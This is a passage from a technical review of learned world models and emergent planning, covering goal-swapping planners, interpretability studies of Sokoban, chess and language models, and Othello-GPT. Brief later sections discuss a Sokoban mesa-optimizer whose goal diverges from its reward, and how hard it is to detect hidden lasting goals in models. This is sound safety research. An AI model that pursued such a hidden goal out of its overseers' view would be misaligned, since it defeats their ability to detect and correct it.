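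Search with a perfect simulator of the game helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But even these agents did much worse than agents trained directly on the new kind of maze, so an accurate model and a long search were not enough. The search still relied on a policy and value estimates learned in other mazes. Hamrick and colleagues point out that search can't make up for a policy and value estimates that don't work in new situations, but an agent that has ones that do may not need a model at all.

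In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), Anand, Walker and colleagues found larger benefits with a different approach. They trained agents on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on new levels. The maximum score is 1.

| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.36 |
| Model-free, but also learns a world model | 0.45 |
| MuZero, which also plans with its model | 0.50 |
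| MuZero with extra training in prediction | 0.57 to 0.64 |

The second agent never planned with its world model, but learning to predict still helped, probably by giving the network a better internal representation of the game. Learning to predict accounts for 0.09 of the 0.14 difference between the model-free agent and MuZero, and planning accounts for the other 0.05.

The extra training in the last row is *self-supervised*: the agent learns from its own observations, without rewards. In one version it reconstructs the screen images, and in another it predicts its own future internal states. The planner stays the same, so the improvement of up to 0.14 comes from better learning. The training helped a lot when agents had seen 100 or more levels, but barely helped when they had seen only 10.

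These results suggest that this kind of generality comes mainly from the predictor. They are compatible with the Minipacman experiment, where even a perfect simulator helped only a little, because the simulator replaced only the world model, while self-supervised training also improves the representation that the policy and value estimates use. On entirely new tasks with a robot arm, however, Anand and colleagues found that extra training in prediction brought no consistent improvement, although MuZero still did better than the model-free agent.

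## Experiments that give a learned world model new goals

Some experiments test whether a learned world model can be used for a goal that wasn't part of its training. Researchers train a model on recordings without rewards, choose a goal only afterwards, and have a planner search for actions that achieve it. Switching search on and off in AlphaGo Zero and MuZero doesn't test this, because both systems train and play for the same reward.

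### Planning from recordings without rewards

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Record what an agent observes and does. The actions can be random, and nobody marks any outcome as good or bad.
2. Train a world model on the recordings. An *encoder* turns each image into a list of numbers, its *representation*. A predictor takes a representation and an action and returns the next representation.
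3. Choose a goal, usually an image of the desired result, and encode it in the same way.
4. Search for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome has a representation close to the goal's.
5. Carry out the first action, observe the real result, and plan again from there.

A common method for step 4 is to draw several hundred random action sequences, keep the best few, draw new sequences that resemble those, and repeat. Only steps 3 and 4 use the goal, so changing it requires no further training. Changing the goal in this way is the closest practical counterpart to replacing the bracketed sum in AIXI's formula while keeping the universal mixture.

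In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared this procedure with five methods that learn a policy and don't plan. Four train goal-conditioned policies, which learn to get from one point of a recording to another. The fifth, HILP, is a *zero-shot* method, which aims to handle new tasks without further training. It learns a representation in which the distance between two situations is proportional to the number of steps between them. It also learns a policy that can move in any direction through that representation.

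The comparison used 23 datasets from two navigation environments. In the simpler environment, an agent starts in one room and has 200 steps to go through a door and reach a random point in another. Each method learned from 3 million recorded steps.

| Method | Success with good recordings | Success when no recording passes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Four goal-conditioned methods | 86% to 96% | 8% to 26% |
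| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| Planning with a learned model | 80% | 34% |

With good recordings, planning did worst. Sobal and colleagues suggest this is because the world model learns only how the agent moves, so it benefits less from recordings of efficient routes. When no recording went through the door, planning did better than the goal-conditioned policies, which had been trained only on goals in the same room. HILP also handled this case without planning, so a planner isn't the only way to combine pieces of experience into a new route.

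Planning also worked better than the goal-conditioned policies when the recorded agent moved at random. With only a few thousand recorded steps, it was the best of the six methods and succeeded almost half the time.

Sobal and colleagues then changed the goal from reaching a place to keeping away from a pursuer. For the planner, they only had to reverse the sign of the distance, much as the lever agent could add up $1-r$ instead of $r$. For HILP, they reversed the direction of travel. The goal-conditioned policies accept only places to reach, so they could not be given this goal. The planner escaped more often than HILP and kept further away.

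The planner's largest advantage was in mazes with new layouts. Every method reached 100% success when trained and tested in one fixed maze. After training on random movement in as few as five mazes, only the planner reliably reached goals in unfamiliar ones. But testing the planner took about 100 times as long as testing the policies. The environments were simple and had no randomness, and Sobal and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to physical robots.

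### Robot arms and goals in words

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to harder tasks. They used an existing encoder, DINOv2, trained on a large collection of images, and trained only the predictor. Planning towards a goal image succeeded in 98% of trials in a maze, 96% in a room with a wall, 92% with a simulated two-jointed arm and 90% in Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. DreamerV3, an established world model, learned from the same recordings without rewards. It succeeded in every trial in the maze and the room with a wall, but in only 30% of Push-T trials.

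*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports trials with robot arms in two laboratories, without any training for the specific tasks. The arms always reached a target position. They grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. They picked up the cup and placed it elsewhere in 80% of trials, and did the same with the box in 65%. For this last task, however, the researchers supplied three goal images in turn, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place.

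Goal images are inconvenient because they require a picture of a task that nobody has done yet. *Grounded World Model* (2026) uses written instructions instead. An existing network maps videos and sentences into a shared representation, and the world model predicts the future in that representation. The planner then picks the action whose predicted future best matches the instruction. In simulation, this method solved 87% of 288 tasks with unfamiliar instructions and scenes. Ten vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into robot movements, averaged 22% after training for this kind of task.

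On a physical arm, the planner completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place tasks. A system built from separate modules, which used a leading vision-language model to interpret the scene, completed 52. This is strong evidence that one world model can be used for many goals, although each task was short. Much of the flexibility also comes from the video-and-language network, which already relates words to events without the planner.

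Learned models have also become faster and more accurate over long plans. LeWorldModel, which Lucas Maes and colleagues released in 2026, trains a small encoder and predictor together. It predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction into the next, so errors can build up. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) changes the model to predict the result of a whole action sequence directly. Average success on four tasks rose from 85.8% to 90.5%, and planning time fell from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds. Success reached 92.0% when the planner also avoided plans where two prediction methods disagreed about the outcome.

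### Accurate predictions and bad plans

The procedure assumes that a plan is good if its predicted outcome is close to the goal. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee this. In the extreme case, an encoder gives every image the same representation, so the next representation is perfectly predictable but every plan looks equally good. LeWorldModel's training includes a term that discourages this. When Wang, Zuo and colleagues removed the term in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), the worst of a set of random plans appeared only about 0.5% further from the goal than the best, and success in Push-T fell from 49% to 2%.

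A less extreme encoder can preserve all the relevant information and still arrange it badly. Let $c_{\text{real}}$ be how far from the goal a plan really ends, and $c_{\text{latent}}$ the distance that the planner calculates. Wang and colleagues show that

$$\mu\,c_{\text{real}} - \epsilon \;\le\; c_{\text{latent}} \;\le\; L\,c_{\text{real}} + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest prediction error, and $\mu$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest factors by which the encoder stretches distances. Suppose that predictions are perfect, so $\epsilon = 0$, and that the encoder stretches distances by a factor between 1 and 2. A plan that ends 1 unit from the goal can appear up to 2 units away. A worse plan that ends 1.5 units away can appear at exactly 1.5, and the planner will then choose it.

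To test a model for this problem, Wang and colleagues drew 64 random plans, ranked them by the planner's distance and by the real distance, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. They repeated this for 30 pairs of starting points and goals. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings always agree, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Their remedy adds two small networks during training. One learns to infer which action led from one representation to the next, and the other learns to infer the recorded action from the representations of the current state and the goal. Training these networks pushes the encoder towards representations that reflect what actions do. The researchers discard both networks before planning.

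After one pass through the training data for Push-T, the remedy raised success from 49.3% to 92.7%. Simple tests of what information the representations contained gave nearly the same scores for both models. The correlation between rankings rose only from 0.28 to 0.41, and this can't explain the whole improvement, because with only the first extra network the correlation was 0.42 but success was 64.0%. Much of the difference disappeared with more training. After ten passes, the improved model succeeded in 98.7% of trials, against a published 96% for LeWorldModel. In a task with two rooms, though, a gap of nine percentage points remained.

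Two points on opposite sides of a wall can have similar representations even though the route between them is long, so a planner that measures only the distance between representations may head for the wall. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call this a latent shortcut in *Predictive but Not Plannable*. They add that LeWorldModel trains on single steps, while a planner uses it to predict many steps in a row.

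The proposed remedy is to train the model on longer predictions and add a network that estimates whether one situation can be reached from another within a given number of steps. The network's training labels come from the recordings. If a recording goes from A to B in eight steps, B is labeled reachable from A within ten steps but not within five. The planner can also use these estimates when it compares plans.

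| Training | Success in the Wall task |
|---|---|
| LeWorldModel with extra training | 52.8% |
| Reachability added | 60.0% |
| Longer predictions added | 69.6% |
| Both added, standard planner | 74.8% |
| Complete method | 83.6% |

The remedy helped most in this task, where an agent must get past a wall, and made no real difference in Push-T. This fits the explanation. The labels are imperfect because there may be a five-step route from A to B that no recording contains. *DINO-WM* reached 96% in its Wall task without this training, so the severity of the problem seems to depend on the encoder.

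Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, look at actions instead of distances. If two actions change the representation in nearly the same way, a planner has little basis for choosing between them. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a small network to recover the action from the representations before and after it. They compared many versions of a model on a task where a simulated arm moves a cube. The network's performance on real transitions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success, compared with 0.50 for the model's prediction accuracy.

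They then trained models to make actions easier to recover. Success in the cube task rose from 74% to 84% when the training used real transitions, but only to 78% when it used the model's predicted transitions. The predictor receives the action as an input, so it can copy the action into its output in a form that never occurs in representations of real images. This copy makes the action easy to recover but contains no information about what the action does. But in two easier tasks, training on predicted transitions worked at least as well, so the evidence for this distinction comes mainly from the cube task.

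The first extra network of Wang and colleagues does essentially the same thing as the real-transition training of Chen and colleagues, and the approach improved planning in both studies. But all three remedies were developed on LeWorldModel, mostly on the same few simulated tasks, so they may fix a weakness specific to that design.

### Goals beyond the end of the plan

In each of those studies, better training improved the results. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) found a failure that remains even with a perfect world model. They tested a planner on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks that took an expert 16 to 53 steps. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought it closest to a target.

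They replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors, and measured the true distance between the arm, the objects and the target. The success rate was 92% when the target was five steps away but fell to 41% at 20 steps, about the same as the 40% with the learned model. Making the learned predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but didn't help the planner reach more distant targets.

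This happens because distance to the target can be a misleading score for short plans. An arm may have to move away from the target before it can grasp an object, so good actions can increase the distance at first. After only five steps, good and bad plans may also leave the arm about equally far from the target. MuZero avoids this problem with learned value estimates, but those estimates apply to only one goal. Without such estimates for a new goal, a planner has to look further ahead or aim for something closer.

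| How the planner worked with the learned model | Success |
|---|---|
| Looked 5 steps ahead, with no new observations | 23% |
| Looked 5 steps ahead, replanned after every step | 30% |
| Looked 30 steps ahead, with the same computation | 47% |
| Looked 5 steps ahead, with targets 5 steps away | 76% |

The nearby targets in the last row came from an expert's solution to the same task. Choosing a series of intermediate targets is a form of planning, so the expert did part of the planner's work. The world model still mattered, since an untrained predictor given the same kind of help in a separate test succeeded in only 0.8% of trials. Alrasheed and colleagues describe finding such targets without an expert as an open problem.

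A policy can also narrow the planner's search. When a vision-language-action model proposed eight action sequences and the world model chose among them, again with nearby targets, success rose from 65% to 77%. In tasks with new objects or movements, the policy rarely proposed anything useful, and success stayed near zero with or without the world model.

### Models trained for one reward

Some world models are designed to leave out information. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should model only what it needs for planning. Their criterion uses the *Bellman update*, which adds the expected next reward to the discounted value of what follows. This is the calculation that Letcher and colleagues ran in reverse. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value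 functions if the update gives the same result under both models for every pairing of a policy with a value function, even if the models differ in other ways.

Suppose a red key and a blue key both open a door, and the agent gets a reward for going through it. A value-equivalent model can treat the keys as identical, so it is smaller than a complete model but just as good for this goal. If the goal changes to fetching the red key, no planner can use this model to tell which key to pick up. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents the freedom to ignore such details as an advantage over ordinary models, and it is one when the task is fixed.

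Grimm and colleagues count MuZero among the systems that follow this principle. MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and its own choices, but it doesn't have to predict the next image. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how close MuZero's model comes to value equivalence. The researchers trained agents to balance a pole, land a spacecraft and play the video game Breakout, then compared the rewards the model predicted for action sequences with the rewards those sequences brought.

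The errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for MuZero's own behaviour, and were larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training very inaccurately evaluated the better policies that the same agents learned later, which limits how much such models can help in finding better policies.

To isolate the model, He and colleagues stopped using MuZero's policy to guide the search and replaced the learned values with random continuations. With the learned model, this search partly worked on the pole task but did much worse than the same search with the real environment. It failed completely on the other two tasks. Hamrick and colleagues had traced a similar collapse to MuZero's value estimates, and the pole experiment shows that the model can also be at fault.

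As with the value estimates, the errors were smaller when the policy guided the search. This guidance is a disadvantage for a new goal, which may require actions that the old policy avoided. He and colleagues changed only the policy, not the reward, so they didn't test new goals directly. A new goal would be harder for MuZero than a new policy, because its model has never learned to predict the new reward.

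### Exploring first and learning the task later

MuZero can learn more widely useful knowledge if it explores before it has a task. In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) first trained agents with a curiosity reward, which was higher for observations unlike those already seen. The agents then continued training on a real task. The model-based agent was a version of MuZero that also learned to predict its own future representations. The model-free agent had the same basic network but no dynamics model.

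In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agents explored for 150 million steps and then had one million steps to learn the task.

| Exploration | Learning the task | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Model-based | 8.5 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.9 |
| Model-based | Model-free | 5.0 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 9.3 |
| Model-based | Model-based | 12.7 |

Human experts score 14.3 on the task. Model-based exploration helped only when the agent kept its world model for the task. The model-free learner could reuse the encoder and the policy but not the dynamics model, and it did worse than an agent that had never explored.

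Walker and colleagues also reset individual parts of the agent after exploration. Resetting the dynamics model lowered performance, and resetting the policy lowered it more. Resetting the estimates of reward and value made no difference. Transferring the dynamics model alone would therefore have lost part of the benefit, even though the policy had learned to satisfy curiosity rather than to survive.

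Exploration helped less in other environments. It sped up learning for a simulated robot at a desk but didn't improve the final result. In another set of robot tasks, it gave only a slight advantage, which disappeared after about 20 million frames of training. The arm moved in a familiar way in these tasks, but the objects were new and behaved in unfamiliar ways.

### When a goal can be swapped

A planner can pursue a new goal without retraining the world model if the training recordings cover the situations the goal involves, the representation keeps the details the goal depends on, and the planner can measure progress towards it. *DINO-WM* illustrates the need for coverage. Zhou and colleagues' planner succeeded in 82% of trials when a wall and its door were moved to new positions, but in 34% when it had to push objects with unfamiliar shapes after training on only four shapes. Reward-free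 exploration can guarantee enough coverage in principle, but Jin and colleagues' guarantee applies only when the number of states is manageable.

Zhou and colleagues also tested different representations with the same planner. Their usual encoder describes each patch of an image separately. When they used a single summary of the whole image instead, success in the maze barely changed (98% to 96%), but success in Push-T fell from 90% to 44%. They attribute the drop to lost spatial detail. TD-MPC2, which normally uses rewards to shape its representation, failed in every trial of four tasks when trained without them.

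The measure of progress is difficult to assign to either the predictor or the planner. In AIXI, a designer writes the score, and expectimax can use any score because it searches to the end of the agent's lifetime. When the goal is an image, the score comes from distances that the encoder learned before anyone chose the goal. Replacing the image takes no effort, but if those distances are misleading for the new goal, the designer has to retrain the model, supply intermediate targets, or run a much longer search.

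## Inspection of trained networks for hidden planners and world models

A network trained as a single piece might contain a planner or a world model that nobody designed. Its behaviour alone can't show whether it does, so researchers look inside the network.

### Reading and changing activations

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a set of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some quantity from the activations, such as what is on a particular square in a board game. A *linear* probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can't do much computation of its own. Researchers usually train the same kind of probe on the raw input or on an untrained network for comparison. If the comparison probe does just as well, the original probe's success is not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

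Even a good probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, but counting in twos requires no planning.

*Interventions* test whether the network uses the information. Researchers change some activations and see how the output changes. They can set activations to zero (*ablation*), replace them with activations from a different input (*patching*), or shift them in a chosen direction by adding a fixed set of numbers (*steering*).

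### A Sokoban agent with no planning module

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. DRC, a model-free agent that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, plays the game well without a search procedure, and it plays better with extra computing time before its first move. That suggests planning, but learned rules of thumb might have the same effect.

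*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for plans inside a three-layer DRC agent. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and carries them from one step to the next. The agent runs through the layers three times before each move. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for the square, but did far better than a probe given the board itself.

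Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded plan matched its later actions more closely.

To find out whether the agent follows these plans, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They steered its activations towards "never" along the short route and towards the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

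| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Same, with random vectors | Route of a box | Same, with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random vectors varied widely from one set to another, but the differences are large, especially in the third layer. This is good evidence that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of individual examples.

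Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. They found that the plan is stored in *channels*, each of which holds one number per square. A high value in a "push right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right when it is on that square. The network builds its plan as follows:

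1. It activates short pieces of path next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. It extends each piece by a square or so at a time, preferably in a straight line.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase it, so that an alternative can take over.
4. If two paths for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Erasing the contents of the 59 channels that represent paths lowered the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4.

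Those weights also encode where each move leads, which is part of a world model. The network has therefore learned both to plan and to predict some consequences of its actions, using the same weights for both. There is no obvious way to delete its planner and keep its predictor, as one can with AIXI's formula.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which chooses a move without tree search. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4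 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that strongly affected the network's choice. They then copied the activations of one square from the changed board into the network's run on the original. Patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square they had changed, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

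This experiment followed only one line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that the network also considers alternatives. Disrupting the squares involved in one good line often made the network choose another. Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and weak ones from the seventh, though these effects depended heavily on the type of position.

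Leela's training limits what these results show. The network was trained to imitate the output of tree search, so it may have learned look-ahead from that search. The Sokoban agent was not trained to imitate search, which makes it better evidence that planning can arise from reward alone. The chess results also make it harder to interpret experiments that remove search from a trained program. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the "searchless" chess network of Ruoss and colleagues may search internally, because its design and strength are similar to Leela's.

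A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela would have chosen the correct move at an intermediate layer but did not choose it in the final output. Look-ahead worked much as usual in these puzzles, but the late layers shifted the choice towards safer moves. Steering against this shift recovered 71.7% of the solutions. In 97.0% of the puzzles, Leela's estimate of the winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. Finding a planner inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

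### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, writes a rhyming couplet, it sometimes chooses the rhyme before writing the second line.

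The researchers approximated parts of the model with a network of 30 million *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognizable concept. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

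"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated. Either its method missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan. The paper also reports that the method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

Hanna and Ameisen require that, for a model to be planning, an internal representation must cause it to produce a particular later word and also make it prepare for that word in the preceding text. They found both effects in Qwen-3 models on a simple task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model, the largest with the necessary analysis tools, usually succeeded, and suppressing its features for the planned word made it do worse.

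In couplets, by contrast, the larger models chose a rhyme in advance without clearly preparing for it. Steering them towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, while without steering they rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word, and had the models complete them without seeing the first line. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line helped lead to it. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, but their test requires only that the rest of the line make the rhyme somewhat more likely. Hanna and Ameisen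 tested whether changing the planned rhyme made the model prepare for the new one.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes to test whether language models writing rhyming couplets store a plan for the rhyme at the line break. In the largest models of three families, the probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at that point. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of cases in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept drawing on the last word of the first line. Probes alone would therefore have overstated how many models store a plan at the line break. The result rules out such a plan in these two models but not every form of planning, because they could still use the last word of the first line to prepare for the rhyme.

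Many of the models that Maar and colleagues tested were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The results from these models and the Sokoban agent suggest that training for prediction or reward alone can produce some internal planning. A system designed without a planning module may therefore still learn to plan, which is a problem for safety proposals that rely on leaving the module out.

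Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language-model training puts little pressure on a model to plan. The model always receives the correct preceding words, even if it failed to predict them, so it never has to deal with the results of bad preparation. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from what it wrote itself, which may encourage planning.

### Board positions in an Othello network

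The same methods can test whether a predictor has learned a world model. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. Each move can flip several of the opponent's discs, so the network can't work out the position just by recording where players have placed discs. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that the network has eight layers and 25.3 million parameters and was trained on 20 million random games.

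*Emergent World Representations* (2022) used probes to read the board from Othello-GPT's activations. It then edited the activations to match a different board, and the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. But the probes had to be nonlinear, and nonlinear probes can do more computation than linear ones, so they might have computed part of the board state themselves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely resolved this doubt. The network labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe can read the board, and linear edits also change the predicted moves.

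*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested the claim against a demanding baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The linear probe was 99% accurate and achieved 92% of the possible improvement over this baseline, so the network has clearly learned to track flips.

A planner needs more than a representation of the current board. *MetaOthello* (2026) notes that researchers who inspect networks use "world model" to mean an internal representation of the current state, not a model of how the state will change. An outside planner could predict the effect of a possible move by adding it to the list of moves, running the network again and reading the new board with a probe. But the planner would have to supply the goal and the search, because Othello-GPT learned which moves are legal, not which are good.

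### Accurate predictions without a coherent model

A network can predict well without a model that a planner could use. For example, a network trained on taxi routes through a city can usually predict a legal next turn even when it has lost track of its position, because most intersections allow a driver to turn left, turn right or go straight on. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Vafa and colleagues, uses a stricter test. If two routes end at the same intersection, a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. One network scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn, but 50% when it covered longer continuations.

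Vafa and colleagues also tested one Othello network trained on random games and another trained on championship games. Only the first passed. When the researchers replaced some of the predicted moves with other legal ones, the first network still produced nearly perfect games, while the second failed immediately. Strong players rarely make bad moves, so championship games contain few of the positions that follow from them. A planner has to predict what happens after bad moves in order to reject them.

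*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) continues this work with sequences designed to expose errors. It warns that probes can make an implicit world model seem sounder than it is.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), also by Vafa and colleagues, tests whether a network that predicts the paths of planets has learned the physics behind them. The researchers gave the network a small amount of data on a new task and examined how it extrapolated. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate in line with Newton's forces. This one predicted the orbits very accurately, but its force predictions implied a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up that looks for the cause, reports that the failure persisted in a GPT-2-sized network trained on up to 20 billion tokens.

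Such a network may be enough for an astronomer to forecast an orbit. But a planner that needs to predict where a spacecraft will go if it fires its engine must account for how forces change motion, and a pattern that fits undisturbed orbits may give the wrong answer. Vafa and colleagues found that models with a stronger tendency towards the correct world model also did better after further training on new tasks that depend on it. These failures show that high accuracy on familiar data doesn't establish that a planner can rely on a predictor. They don't reveal a general limit, since the random-game Othello network shows that prediction can produce a coherent model.

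### Look-ahead and lasting goals

The plans in these studies are short-lived. A plan for a rhyme matters only until the end of the line, and a plan in Sokoban only until the end of the level. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied receives only the current position, so it has to look ahead again on every move. An agent with a lasting goal would also keep the same aim when its circumstances changed and find new ways to achieve it.

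The Sokoban agent comes closest. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer*, a term from 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They also found that its goal differs slightly from the reward it was trained on. The reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step, but the path channels don't represent the length of a plan. The agent usually prefers shorter paths, but only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Its goal carries over from one level to the next, but only as weights that connect boxes to targets, and nothing suggests that it could use them for any other purpose.

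Hanna and Ameisen found no general-purpose planner in the Qwen-3 models either. The mechanisms the models used to choose between "a" and "an" differed from those they used to rhyme, and a model could plan in one task but not the other. But these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen found stronger signs of planning in larger ones, as did Ma and Rui.

A lasting goal would also be harder to find with these methods. Researchers can trace the computation behind a planned rhyme back from the rhyming word, but a hidden goal might influence many outputs without determining any particular word. Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing back from broader actions, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, but researchers would first have to identify the activations that correspond to such an action.

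## Observation of language models turned from predictors into agents

Language models are the closest real example of a broad predictor that learns first and acts later. The first stage of training, *pretraining* on a huge collection of text, produces a base model. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes this model as a passive observer because its predictions cannot change the text it learns from.

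Developers have four ways to make a predictive language model act, and they often combine them. They can ask it what a successful person would do, run it in a loop with tools, use its predictions in a search, or continue its training with reinforcement learning.

### Predicting what successful people do

The simplest way to turn a predictor into an agent uses no planner. The predictor learns from records of behaviour that begin with the outcome, such as "win" or "loss". To get an action, the user starts a new record with "win" and has the model predict what comes next. The user then carries out that action, adds the result to the record and asks for another prediction. Presenting a text to a language model as the work of an expert is a similar but less formal method.

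This is *conditioning on success*. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a \mid \text{success}) \propto P(a)\,P(\text{success} \mid a)$$

so the model favours actions that often led to success, but also actions that were simply common in the data. A planner would ignore how common an action was. It would also estimate the chance of success from its own later choices, not from those of the people in the data.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) shows the difference with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. The best plan is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

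Suppose the predictor learned from players who chose at random. In eight typical games, four start with a diamond and one of those wins, while four start with a heart and two of those win. Given a win by one of these players, the predictor therefore correctly gives a probability of 1/3 that the first card was a diamond and 2/3 that it was a heart. An agent that follows these predictions usually starts with a heart, even though a diamond is better for it because it would go on to complete the winning sequence. It wins 2/3 of its games, compared with 3/8 for the random players.

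Retraining the predictor on games the agent itself has won corrects this. The probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that in games of limited length, this process approaches the best policy if every action starts with some positive probability.

They also tested the method on tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, with 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a draw. When the model moved first, it averaged 0.57 without conditioning and 0.71 when conditioned on winning. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, the conditioned model averaged 0.83.

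### When a model treats its choices as evidence

Conditioning can also fail if the people in the data knew something that the records leave out. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictor that learns from records of the expert's choices doesn't know where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of 1/2. After seeing the expert open box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

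Now the predictor has to choose a box itself. It picks one at random, adds this choice to the record and again predicts a prize with certainty, because a prize followed every choice in its data, but the real chance is 1/2. This error is called the *self-delusion problem*. The model treats its own choice as evidence about the world, although the choice contains no information about where the prize is.

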